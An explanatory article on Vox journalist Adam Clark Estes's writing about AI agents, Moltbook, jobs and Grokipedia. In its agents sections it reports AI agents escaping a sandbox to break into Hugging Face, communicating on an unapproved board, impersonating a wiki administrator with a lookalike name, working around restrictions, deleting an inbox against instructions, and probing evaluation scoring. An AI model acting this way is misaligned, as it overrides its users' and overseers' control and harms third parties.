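# Adam Clark Estes on AI risk, hype and safety at Vox

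## Estes's work at Vox and the debate it enters

Adam Clark Estes is a technology journalist at Vox, an American site that specializes in explaining the news. He writes about the technology people buy and use, which now includes chatbots, AI web browsers and AI agents (systems that take actions, such as using accounts, files and websites, as well as producing text or images). Vox also runs Future Perfect, a section on large and neglected world problems whose writers have long argued that AI could cause a catastrophe.

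### The consumer technology beat

Vox's newsletter page lists Estes as senior technology correspondent and author of "User Friendly," a weekly newsletter meant "to make sure tech is working for you, instead of overwhelming you." That is the aim of service journalism, written for readers who want to know what to do about a phone they already own or a subscription they are considering.

Estes joined Recode, a technology site that belonged to Vox Media, as deputy editor, according to Talking Biz News, which tracks hiring in business journalism. Estes had previously spent two years covering media and technology at The Atlantic, covered science and technology as an associate editor for Vice Media's Motherboard blog, and then worked at Gizmodo as news editor and later senior editor.

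The archives from those years show Estes's habits of phoning sources and complaining at length about products from personal use. For a Motherboard story on 3D-printed guns, listed on Vice's *Adam Clark Estes* page, Estes called the federal firearms bureau to ask what makes a gun reliable. Kotaku Australia's *Adam Clark Estes* page includes a piece in which Estes regrets an iPhone XS whose glass had picked up a network of scratches in a little over three months. Estes also wrote about policy. Benton Institute's *Adam Clark Estes* page, on a site about broadband policy, lists pieces on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites and on whether the internet would hold up during the pandemic.

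At Vox, Estes usually tries a product, talks to people who know more about it, and tells readers whether it is worth using. In *AI Agents Could Change Your Life* (2026), for instance, Estes starts using Anthropic's Claude Cowork, interviews a professor, a security researcher and an Anthropic product lead, and warns readers against a riskier tool.

AI is only part of what Estes covers. Of the six Estes pieces on Vox's *Technology* page from the end of 2025, three are about other subjects: a month without podcasts, a club for people who want to quit their smartphones, and the dangers of buy-now-pay-later loans at Christmas. The three AI columns cover jobs, Grokipedia (Musk's AI-written rival to Wikipedia) and ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser described in the page's summary as "a glimpse into the future, even if it doesn't work right."

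A beat like this favors evidence about products that people can already use. A week with a browser will reveal faults that customers could run into, but very little about systems that no company has released. A columnist could therefore be deeply worried about those systems and still have few occasions to write about them.

### Future Perfect

Future Perfect, which Vox launched on October 15, 2018, started from nearly the opposite premise. One of the people behind it told Schmidt (2018), in *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?*, that it grew from a sense that some important topics "didn't get as much coverage in traditional journalism sections." The section drew on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and some philosophy to work out where time and money do the most good. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first writers, gave a talk about its first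 year, *Future Perfect*, in which she traced the idea to Dylan Matthews, who had already written about the movement for Vox, and Ezra Klein, a Vox founder. Matthews and Klein, both of whom she described as effective altruists, wanted to step back from the news cycle.

Vox launched *Future Perfect* with a Rockefeller Foundation grant of $380,000 over 14 months, Nieman Lab reported. The section opened with three writers, a podcast and a newsletter, and had a team of nine by August 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on it lists the major donors after Rockefeller as James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020 and 2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021 to 2023).

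Vox's Future Perfect section covered the dangers of AI early on. In *Vox's Future Perfect is hiring*, Piper (2021) listed the case for catastrophic AI risk among the stories Piper was proudest of, alongside malaria vaccines and plant-based meat. In a letter to readers, the section's editor, Bryan Walsh (2024), described a broader scope, covering the policies, people and innovations that could improve the future, and counted AI among them "for better and for worse."

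Estes chooses stories for his newsletter by what a technology does for its user, while Future Perfect's writers choose theirs by how large a problem is and how few people are working on it. By Future Perfect's criteria, a small chance of an enormous disaster can outrank a common annoyance.

In practice, the sections overlap, so a writer's section doesn't show their opinion of AI danger. On that same end-of-2025 page, Future Perfect writers cover AI forced on office workers and synthetic voices of dead celebrities, both of which would fit a consumer column, while an essay headlined "The most likely AI apocalypse" comes from another part of Vox.

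### Money, disclosure and independence

Vox has had financial ties to the industry it covers. In May 2024 Vox Media, then the site's parent company, signed a multi-year agreement that allows OpenAI to train its models on the publisher's archive, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). Vox Media also got technology from the deal. OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with Vox Media* describes tools for readers and staff, including a gift-recommendation service that runs on OpenAI's software.

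Some journalists objected to the deal. The New York Magazine Union, whose members worked for another Vox Media title, complained that they first heard of it when management announced it as done. A writer at Aftermath, an independent games site, praised individual Vox Media reporters but argued that readers could not trust the company's reporting on AI once OpenAI had "cashed a cheque with ownership." That goes further than the facts allow. The contract is a reason to check the coverage for softness, but each article has to be judged separately.

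Future Perfect has a link to a different company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named James McClave, whose foundation is BEMC, among the investors. It is hard to guess which way that interest would push a reporter, since Anthropic both sells AI and warns loudly about it.

Vox has disclosed both ties to readers. Its articles on AI have included a parenthetical note that Vox Media is one of several publishers with OpenAI partnerships, and Future Perfect pieces on Anthropic have included one about the BEMC connection. Its written rule is a little narrower. In its ethics guidelines, Vox (2026) commits to disclosing when it writes about a company with which it has "a current grant funding or investment relationship." Neither a licensing contract nor a donor's private shareholding clearly fits that description.

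Vox takes money from advertisers, members and philanthropic grants, and earns commissions on some product links. It maintains that none of this affects what its journalists write and that funders cannot have an article removed. 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* gives some outside support for this claim in Future Perfect's case. It describes Rockefeller as having given the section very little editorial direction, though 80,000 Hours is itself an effective altruist organization and unlikely to be hostile to the section.

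Critics of grant-funded journalism tend to worry that donors decide which subjects get a staff, even without editing the stories. The Real News Network raised this objection to another Vox section, "The Case for Growth," because billionaire John Arnold's foundation pays for all of it. The same dispute has reached AI reporting across the industry. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported on journalists whose jobs the Tarbell Center funds. The center responded that it keeps a strict firewall between its money and the journalists' work, and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit them.

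The OpenAI agreement matters more to Estes's work than the grants do, because Estes reviews OpenAI's products but does not write for Future Perfect. In May 2026 James Murdoch's company Lupa Systems agreed to buy part of Vox Media, reportedly for more than $300 million. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed Vox.com among the properties included and The Verge among those left out. Fortune (2026) reported that Jim Bankoff, who ran the old company, would run the new one. The OpenAI agreement dates from 2024 and may not bind the new owner.

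### Catastrophe and present harm

The case for catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, begins with how companies make these systems. Engineers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing its aims line by line, and many different aims could produce the same good scores. Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which aims a model has ended up with, so it might behave well in testing and pursue something else once its circumstances change. People can notice this in a weak system and retrain it, but a system that can plan is harder to correct, because being switched off or rewritten would stop it from reaching almost any goal. It would therefore have a reason to hide the mismatch, or to gather money and access before anyone stepped in. Misuse is the other route to disaster, since a perfectly obedient system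 could help someone build a weapon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most absolute version of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the reasoning doesn't require certainty, since a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe would be enough to alarm most people.

Some people would put near-term harms first, meaning damage from systems already in use, such as false information, lost data, security breaches or lost jobs. These harms have identifiable victims, and people can check the facts. An investigator can trace how a leak happened, and a regulator can see whether a fix worked. Forecasts of catastrophe depend partly on systems nobody has built, which makes them hard to test and easy to distort. Some people also suspect that talk of godlike machines is a form of advertising and hype (claims about AI that go beyond the evidence available when people make them),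 and that it draws lawmakers away from duller questions such as who pays when a chatbot gets something wrong. Some on this side also predict that AI will turn out to be a normal technology and spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Putting near-term harms first doesn't depend on that prediction, since someone could think catastrophe quite possible and still believe that the useful work is on current harms.

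The other camp replies that product safety improves through accidents, but nobody would get to learn from a permanent loss of control. Much of the disagreement is about whether small failures will give enough warning of large ones. If they will, fixing today's problems is also the best way to prepare for later ones. But a good record on ordinary faults would be little evidence of safety if a capable system could pass every test until it no longer had to.

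In a newsletter recommending one of its own essays on the Yudkowsky and Soares book, Vox described a polarized debate, with one side predicting that AI will kill everyone and the other expecting a technology like any other. These forecasts conflict, but the concerns behind them are compatible, and a single event can raise both. Suppose an AI agent with access to someone's laptop deletes a folder it was supposed to tidy. The owner has lost some photographs, which is a near-term harm, and a system has also taken an action that its user did not want and could not stop in time. Tighter permissions and a log of the agent's actions would help with both problems. The two sides compete mostly over money, political attention and a few policies, such as a halt to building more capable models, that make sense mainly to people who fear AI will kill everyone.

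Barack Obama publicly expressed both concerns in September 2026, days after researchers at leading AI labs had warned of an existential risk. Gil (2026) reported in *Barack Obama* that the former president welcomed the labs' agreement on slowing down and named economic disruption, inequality and catastrophe as possible results of bad choices. Obama also said he was not a doomer, which he defined as someone who thinks AI "will inevitably lead to humanity's destruction." Gil thought Obama was trying to have it both ways. That may be true of the politics, but the position is consistent, because a person can fear catastrophe without thinking it inevitable.

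### What a reader can learn from columns

That distinction matters for reading Estes, because debunking one scare doesn't settle the larger question. A report that a particular group of AI agents isn't plotting anything is a claim only about those agents in that month.

Headlines are weak evidence of what a columnist thinks. Editors usually choose them, and Vox's guidelines let staff brainstorm them with AI tools, provided the writer, an editor and a standards team then review the result. The February 2026 column ran on Vox under "AI agents could change your life — if they don't ruin it first," but a blog that reposted it kept only the optimistic first half of the headline. In the opening of the Vox version, a professor calls this an incredibly exciting time to use computers, then adds, "Be cautious, be cautious, be cautious." The repost omits that warning, which makes the professor seem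 purely enthusiastic.

A view quoted in Estes's work is not necessarily Estes's own. Reporters quote people because they are informed or influential, and sometimes because they disagree with one another. Estes opens the November 2025 jobs column by contrasting researchers who see no unusual disruption from AI with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has predicted that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Estes then asks which view is right. MIT FutureTech's *Here’s a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) excerpts the column.

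The best evidence of Estes's views is a sentence in Estes's own voice, especially one that states a fear, makes a recommendation or names a tool Estes refuses to install. Even then, a judgment about AI agents from February 2026 applies only to the agents of that time. Silence is the weakest evidence, because Estes also covers smartphones, podcasts and holiday loans, and will leave much about AI unsaid for reasons that may have nothing to do with belief.

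## What Estes wrote about AI agents, an AI uprising and company assurances

Estes published "AI agents could change your life — if they don't ruin it first" on February 5, 2026, eight days after the launch of a website where AI agents seemed to be plotting against people. Most of the column is about ordinary software for everyday chores. A few paragraphs deal with the supposed plot, and in them Estes says directly that AI agents are not turning on humanity.

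### From Operator to Claude Cowork

The column followed a disappointing year for agents. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes how it looks at a web page, then types, clicks and scrolls much as a person would. Over a week of use for a review in the NZ Herald, it booked a restaurant, changed a Facebook privacy setting and helped lower an internet bill, but it also got a calendar date wrong and spent US$31 on a delivery of eggs. Vox covered this first wave of tools in February 2025 in "AI wants to Google for you." By July OpenAI had folded Operator into ChatGPT.

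OpenAI tried again in October with the Atlas browser, which it presented in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) as a step toward "a true super-assistant that understands your world." Estes's Vox column about it, "ChatGPT's new mission is to fix the broken web," had a summary line that called Atlas a glimpse of the future that didn't work right. That proved fairly accurate. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI said Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, less than ten months after its launch, and moved the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex.

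In *AI Agents Could Change Your Life*, Estes recalled that businesses had promoted agents as a breakthrough that would let one person do the job of ten, and that AI browsers were supposed to book people's travel and do their shopping. By the holidays, Estes wrote, "none of these scenarios had really panned out." Estes thought this changed completely over the next six weeks or so: "The agentic AI era is finally and suddenly here."

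The column credits a handful of new tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, took off in December and lets one person have many agents write software at once. The Argument pointed out that Claude Code runs through a command line, where the user types instructions as text, and that most people had never heard of such agents. Claude Cowork, a simpler version for office workers, cost at least $17 a month at the time. OpenAI's rival, Codex, had just become available as a desktop app and was free for a limited period.

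OpenClaw was the riskiest of the group. Its Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, was semi-retired and playing with AI coding tools when it became a hit, according to Quartz. The program runs on its owner's computer, where it can read and manage files directly and connect to messaging apps such as Signal (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes people using it to send emails, manage calendars and check in for flights. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, dropped that name when Anthropic complained that it sounded like Claude, tried Moltbot for a few days and then renamed it OpenClaw.

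Estes announced a new era on little evidence. Estes had only just started using Cowork, and much of the column's enthusiasm comes from Chris Callison-Burch, the University of Pennsylvania professor whose repeated call for caution appears in the opening of the Vox version. Still, the judgment held up. By September 2026, few people doubted that agents could get things done, and Fortune (2026) was reporting on a Microsoft app that offered agents to business customers and on OpenAI agents that had broken into websites.

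### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that looks a lot like Reddit, set off the talk of an uprising. Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026, to "give AI a place to hang out." He made it by vibe coding, which means he described the software he wanted to an AI and the AI wrote the code.

An owner told an AI agent to join Moltbook, usually after giving it a few simple personality traits, and the agent then posted through a connection designed for software. Renstrom (2026) put the membership at more than 37,000 agents in the first few days and 1.5 million within a week.

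Agents founded religions and discussed inventing languages that humans couldn't read, "presumably in order to overthrow us," Estes wrote. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the writer Scott Alexander, some of the most popular threads were about the agents' supposed horror at regularly losing their memories.

A couple of days after Moltbook launched, Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, discovered an ordinary but serious flaw. The site had left its database exposed, and anyone who found it could read and change its contents. An intruder could have seen thousands of email addresses and messages, or taken over the site. Nagli told Estes that the flaw wasn't hard to find. He had used Claude Code to look for it, and when he demonstrated the method, Estes realized that the agents that make vibe coding so powerful "also make vibe hacking easy." Someone without much skill could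 ask an agent to build a website or to break into one.

A patch closed the holes, but Nagli had also learned that humans could pose as agents on Moltbook and that readers couldn't tell. Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, posed as one and concluded that the other members were mostly "mimicking sci-fi tropes, not scheming for world domination."

### The case against an uprising

Estes's argument starts from those fakes. A person may have written a frightening post for fun. If a bot wrote it, a person built that bot and gave it instructions. The bot runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its training text includes Reddit and science fiction, so it is no surprise that bots on a copy of Reddit produce science fiction about bots. "So there is no agentic AI uprising," Estes concludes. Earlier in the column, Estes makes a broader claim about the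 danger: "it's not the AI agents I'm worried about. It's the humans behind them."

Many others made similar points that week. Reason (2026) asked how bots that answer one another's posts differ from bots that answer a person's prompts. Quartz also gave the science-fiction explanation. Fortune (2026) revisited a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two chatbots developed a private language. The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but news reports suggested that Facebook had shut the chatbots down because the private language scared their makers. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the project, told Fortune that the reaction to Moltbook felt like watching "that same movie play out over and over again."

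The point about fakes is the weakest part of the argument. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* agreed that readers often could not verify a given post, and reported that several posts about agents wanting to talk in private seemed to be promoting commercial services. But there were far too many posts for people to have written most of them. Alexander connected his own agent to the site, and it wrote the same sort of thing as the others. Much of the strangeness therefore probably came from bots. This doesn't weaken Estes's conclusion much, because the training-data explanation covers the real posts as well as the fake ones.

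That explanation accounts well for what the bots wrote but is less help in predicting what an agent might do. A chatbot playing a rebellious machine produces only text, whereas an agent playing the same part might have someone's passwords. Alexander worried about this at the time. He described a scenario in which agents complaining about memory loss began to build software to fix it, and people attached that software to their own agents. The talk would then have had consequences outside the forum, whatever inspired it. But nobody had reported a catastrophe by the time Estes wrote, and his column's conclusion is about what had happened so far.

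Estes doesn't present the argument as a reply to the general case for catastrophic risk, and it would be a weak one. That case is about systems that might hide their aims, whereas Moltbook's bots declared their rebellion publicly on a forum where their owners had sent them.

Estes's claim about "the humans behind them" is broader, and in February there was good evidence for it. Anyone, including thieves, could use Nagli's method, and in November 2025 Vox's Joshua Keating had covered Chinese hackers who tricked Claude into attacking governments and companies. In both examples, the danger comes from a person with bad intentions using a more powerful tool.

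Big Technology, an industry newsletter, drew a different lesson from Moltbook, calling it a warning that a more serious version of such agents might escape human control. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdStrike, told the newsletter that when agents act independently and coordinate, "small failures compound very quickly." A single flawed instruction could spread through a group of agents within seconds, without anyone intending harm. Estes's image of humans "pulling the levers" fits this poorly, because it suggests that people know what their instructions will do.

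### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Examples of Zaitsev's version soon appeared. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board. Around the same time, Anthropic disclosed that its models had done something similar during security tests. In October, it reported further cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

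Moody (2026), writing for the technology blog Techdirt, described another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. They impersonated the administrator by creating an account whose name looked identical but contained one Cyrillic letter. This happened a few months after people had pretended to be bots on Moltbook, which, unlike the wiki, was built for bots.

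Not everyone thinks these events count against Estes's view. Mike Masnick (2026), also at Techdirt, objected to the word "rogue" because, he wrote, the agents were doing "literally what they were asked to do," which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. Masnick was writing about a ruling that week from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Under the ruling, a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer for the purposes of the federal hacking law, although it may be hard to work out which person.

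Estes's sentence holds up as a statement about responsibility, because people chose the goals, ran the tests and built sandboxes that leaked. It is less helpful for understanding where danger comes from. The people running OpenAI's evaluation did not want a break-in at Hugging Face, and they had tried to keep the agents contained. A system that pursues its assigned goal by means its makers would have forbidden is a small example of what people who fear catastrophe have been predicting, and its literal obedience does not make it more comforting. Moody seems to have felt this too, because the article about the wiki, which also rejects the word "rogue," reports that increasingly worried researchers were calling for a slowdown.

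None of the incidents was an uprising. METR found that the agents attacking Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That looks more like cheating on an exam than a bid for power, although a more capable system that cheated as freely could do much more damage.

It would be unfair to fault a February column for any of this, because the agents on the wiki didn't begin using the administrator's name until late May. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for many months before it became public. Estes accurately described the agents of early 2026. Others made stronger claims that month and have more to retract. Renstrom, in a commentary for the Boston radio station WBUR, called the autonomy of AI agents "both a myth and a marketing ploy."

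One of the later incidents is relevant to Estes's practical advice. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users. Estes's advice about which agents to let into your computer is sensible, but it cannot protect people from agents that a company runs elsewhere. Some of the users whose images were leaked may never have installed an agent.

### What the companies promised

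Early in the column, Estes imagines that an agent with free access to someone's computer might log into a bank account, share passwords or "just delete all your family photos." Estes later asks about lost files in an interview with Cat Wu, Anthropic's product lead for Claude Code, who says Cowork copies all its users' files so that people can recover anything an agent deletes. "We take users' data incredibly seriously," she adds.

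Wu's assurance is better than most because it describes a specific feature that a customer could check. Estes relays it as Wu gave it. A backup would save the family photos, but it wouldn't help with a shared password or an unwanted bank transfer. Estes also attributes the broader promise, writing that companies like Anthropic "say they are doing what they can" to reduce the risks, and leaves readers to decide how much that is worth. He adds that an agent needs access to their accounts, and possibly to the entire computer, to be of much use.

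Estes's firmest advice in the column is not to install OpenClaw. He says that using it safely takes a second computer and, of trying it himself, "I will not." OpenClaw's documentation included much the same warning for anyone unfamiliar with computer security. OpenClaw agents can learn new tasks from downloadable add-ons called "skills," and Renstrom reported that researchers had found hundreds that could expose sensitive information.

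In March, Krebs on Security (2026) recounted how an OpenClaw agent used by Meta's director of AI safety began deleting her inbox in bulk, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The article also cited research showing that many users had left the control page for their OpenClaw installation open to the internet.

Estes ends up "more excited than scared" about agents, reasoning that most people will want one for something dull, like managing an email inbox, rather than for hacking. That guess is surely right, but the safety director's agent was working on an inbox when it went wrong, so a harmless purpose is not much protection. The choice of tool may matter more, and Estes had steered readers away from the one that failed. It is less clear how well Cowork would have done with the same job, since copies of the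 files on a laptop would not necessarily restore messages deleted from an online account.

The Estes articles examined contain no sustained assessment of AI companies' public pledges to limit, test or protect against dangers from their products, which are much bigger promises than Wu's about backups. The closest is a fall 2025 column about children. OpenAI had pledged that year to increase its safeguards for young users and people in crisis, and added parental controls in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The company was also facing a lawsuit from the family of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

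Vox ran the column under the headline "We shouldn't let kids be friends with ChatGPT," with the summary line "OpenAI still isn't doing enough to protect young people." Editors may have written both, but they are much harsher on OpenAI than anything in the agents column is on Anthropic. The higher stakes might explain this, since this column was about children's safety and the other was mostly about lost files. Jim Steyer, who runs the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, had similarly said that AI companions encourage emotional dependency and are not safe for children. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Better safeguards might answer the complaint in the summary line, but the headline is against children being friends with ChatGPT at all.

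## What Estes wrote about jobs, errors and misinformation

In the fall of 2025, a few months before the agents column, Estes wrote about two ways AI could harm people who never use it. Employers could replace them with AI, or AI could publish falsehoods that they then read. He is calm about a frightening forecast in the column on jobs, but close to furious in the one on Grokipedia.

### The October layoffs

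"Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs," from November 28, 2025, opens with layoffs. In the passage MIT FutureTech reproduces, Estes reports over 150,000 in October, the worst October in more than two decades, and says about 50,000 of those "have been attributed to AI."

The second figure looks like a mistake. The totals match those of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that counts the job cuts US employers announce each month. According to its October report, employers cited AI for about 31,000 cuts that month and about 48,000 in the year to date. The monthly figure is a fifth of October's cuts, but the column implies a third.

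Estes warned that it was too soon to tell how much AI was to blame for layoffs, despite what companies were announcing. A chief executive who has hired too many people or whose sales are weak has an obvious reason to blame new technology instead.

In the column, Estes contrasts Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs with a study by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution. The researchers used a US household survey to measure how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their index gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. They made the same calculation for the years when personal computers and then the internet were spreading through offices. The mix had changed only slightly faster in the ChatGPT years than in the internet years, and some of the change had started in 2021, before ChatGPT.

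An index like this would show a collapse in one large occupation but miss pay cuts and jobs whose tasks change while their titles stay the same. Losses spread evenly across occupations wouldn't change it. Trouble among a small group, such as new programmers, would barely affect a figure for the whole workforce. Estes reports that the team attributed recent graduates' difficulties to conditions in particular sectors.

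Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis had taken a different approach that August by comparing occupations. Reason (2025) described their two measures, which were whether a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half and how many workers said they used AI. Unemployment had risen more in the occupations that scored high. Reason called the answer tentative and noncausal, which is fair, since those occupations could have been losing workers for other reasons. It is still less reassuring than the Yale and Brookings result.

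Estes called Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT who studies automation and leads the FutureTech group. Thompson guessed that AI probably was taking over some customer service jobs, because the systems are good at that work. But he would be surprised if they could do as much as the layoff figures implied. He suspected that some employers were blaming AI for cuts they wanted anyway, while others were cutting first and hoping the software would later be able to do the work.

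That last guess has some support. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, quotes a Wall Street Journal story from the same October about layoffs at Amazon and elsewhere, which reported that executives "hope" AI can handle more of the work of well-paid office staff. If Thompson is right, some of the cuts reflect what managers expected of AI in 2025 more than what it could do.

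### Whether earlier technologies are a guide

Vox's summary line for the column was "What history can teach us about the AI job apocalypse." The history is mostly that of the PC and the internet, which changed office work enormously without causing mass unemployment. *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, an interview with an economist, gives a more extreme example. Inventors had an automatic telephone exchange by 1892, yet the number of human operators kept rising until 1920, when AT&T was the largest employer in America. The last manual operator worked until about 1980, although AT&T was a monopoly and could have automated at any time.

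How far this precedent applies to AI depends on what slowed the earlier machines down. Phone companies had to install expensive automatic exchanges city by city, while a business whose staff already work on laptops can start using a new model the week it comes out. The same model can also do parts of many different jobs, which leaves displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. An operator who lost her job in 1925 could become a typist, which was work an automatic exchange could never do.

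Other obstacles still slow adoption. Someone has to take the blame when the software makes a mistake, some customers insist on a person, and many jobs include odd duties that nobody has written down. History is therefore decent evidence that organizations change slowly, but it contains no example of a machine that could do most office work, so we can't tell from it how long they would take to adopt one.

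Thompson doesn't assume the future will resemble the past either. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that AI will change the value of human expertise rather than simply eliminate jobs, but they consider futures ranging from gradual automation to "complete human labor obsolescence." They think it is very difficult to know which occupations will do well.

The predicted mass job losses had not happened by May 2026, when *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, a podcast episode from The Ringer with the economist Alex Imas, noted that employment in software engineering was still growing. Software engineering is a useful test because programming is among the work most exposed to AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had predicted in 2025 that AI would do most programming within a year. Even if he was right, the number of software engineering jobs had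 not fallen. The episode also cited surveys in which most executives expected AI to create jobs or make little difference to hiring. Those surveys deserve less weight because, as Estes argued about layoffs, what executives say about AI doesn't establish how it is affecting employment at their companies.

The public was still worried, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), published the same month. It reported that the average American saw a 22% chance of losing their job within five years, a gloomier answer than people gave during the financial crisis of 2007–09. The magazine itself argued that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented. Eric Levitz took a similar view at Vox in March, in *4 reasons why AI (probably) won't take your job* (2026).

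The jobs column's caution about 2025 held up well through May 2026, but it is less useful as a guide to what comes next. Ten weeks after it, Estes announced a new era in his column on AI agents. The Yale and Brookings data all come from before then, when the main AI tool in most offices was a chatbot.

### Musk's encyclopedia

Estes published his column on Grokipedia on October 30, 2025, three days after the site went live. Vox listed it as "Elon Musk made his own Wikipedia. What could go wrong?" and it also circulated as *Elon Musk created a Wikipedia competitor. What could go wrong?* (2025). Musk's company xAI runs Grokipedia and uses its Grok chatbot to check facts. Estes wrote that the site seemed to take most of its material from Wikipedia, add "some far-right politics and conspiracy theories" to certain topics, and present the result as fact. It had no photos or links. He wrote that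 early analysis suggested "a sort of self-sustaining nuclear reaction of misinformation."

The Week's *Grokipedia* quotes examples from Estes's column. At launch, Grokipedia had no article on apartheid but did have a defense of "white genocide theory," which Estes called one of Musk's ideological obsessions.

Estes's larger complaint is about who controls what people know. He argued that Musk had already used his money and power to turn X into a "misinformation machine," and that an encyclopedia would give him a store of that misinformation. It might then be used to train xAI's models or even competitors' models, whose answers would pass it on to people who never visited Grokipedia. A few days later, McGrady (2025) put this concern in historical terms in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, describing the site as a return to an older kind of reference work, controlled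 from above.

Tech Policy Press' *Grokipedia Won't Destroy Knowledge, But It Might Divide Us More*, by contrast, said there was "no need to panic — yet." It cited Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia that an activist founded in 2006 and that never came close to displacing it. It also advised news outlets not to exaggerate Grokipedia's importance. But Conservapedia appeared long before there were chatbots that could quote it to people who had never heard of it.

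### What researchers found in Grokipedia

Estes was right about the copying. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly all of the 885,279 articles Grokipedia launched with against Wikipedia's. It split each article into short overlapping chunks and used numerical representations of their meaning to measure how similar the matching chunks were. About 56% of the articles carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 90%. The others averaged 77%, and some of those were verbatim copies too. The entry on an Indian power station, which had no notice, reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical slip "Commissioned on 1996."

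The study also supports the column's phrase "certain topics." Articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed more from Wikipedia than other articles did. Wikipedia's best articles were rewritten most heavily, especially biographies and those on politics, society and history.

The evidence on misinformation is less direct. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors blacklist, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never did. Because Wikipedia's own blacklist is a slightly unfair measure of a rival, the researchers also used outside ratings of websites, and Grokipedia again did worse. But blacklisted sources made up only about 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations, and the study did not count false sentences, so it doesn't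 show how often the articles that cited bad sources were wrong.

Individual readers did find errors in Grokipedia. The New York Times reporter Charlie Savage looked up his own entry. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) writes that it gets the biographical basics right but also contains what he calls disinformation, which he thinks Grok produced in a strained attempt to present a conservative viewpoint. Other entries are slanted without being wrong. The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok* concludes that Grokipedia "isn't always 2+2=5 wrong" and lists a pro-Kremlin framing of the war in Ukraine and the omission of Musk's part in dismantling the US foreign aid agency.

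Critics also made mistakes. The fact-checking site PolitiFact (2025) wrongly accused Grokipedia of misstating the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony and had to publish a correction.

Studies of Grokipedia's political slant give a more complicated picture than Estes's column does. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which compares 1,394 pairs of articles, summarizes earlier research that found both encyclopedias mostly frame subjects in left-leaning ways, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, describe the effect as stretching the spectrum. The label "far-right" fits the entries Estes picked out, but it would be a poor description of the average Grokipedia article.

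Estes's fear that the material would spread has partly come true. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. These citations come from chatbots looking things up, which is easier to observe than what companies use to train their models, so Estes's specific worry about training remains untested.

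DiResta and Robertson's main finding, which Estes hadn't expected, was that Grokipedia had stopped changing on about April 24, after growing to more than six million articles. Readers could still suggest corrections, which Grok had once typically decided on in about three minutes, but 13,002 suggestions were unanswered. Some users had been trying since June to add that SpaceX, another Musk company, had gone public. The log of past edits had also become unreliable, with some accepted changes now marked as rejected.

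The column imagined an owner who would use an encyclopedia to push his views. Musk seems instead to have lost interest in Grokipedia for at least three months, but the effect on people with false biographies was much the same because nobody was there to correct them. According to Monakhova's Russian news report, *Grok Has Started Checking Articles Again in Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia*, Grok later resumed checking articles, starting with prominent ones such as those on Barack Obama and Musk. A year after the launch, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many problems with Grokipedia, but thought Wikipedia could learn from its ability to find obscure facts.

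### False answers in AI search

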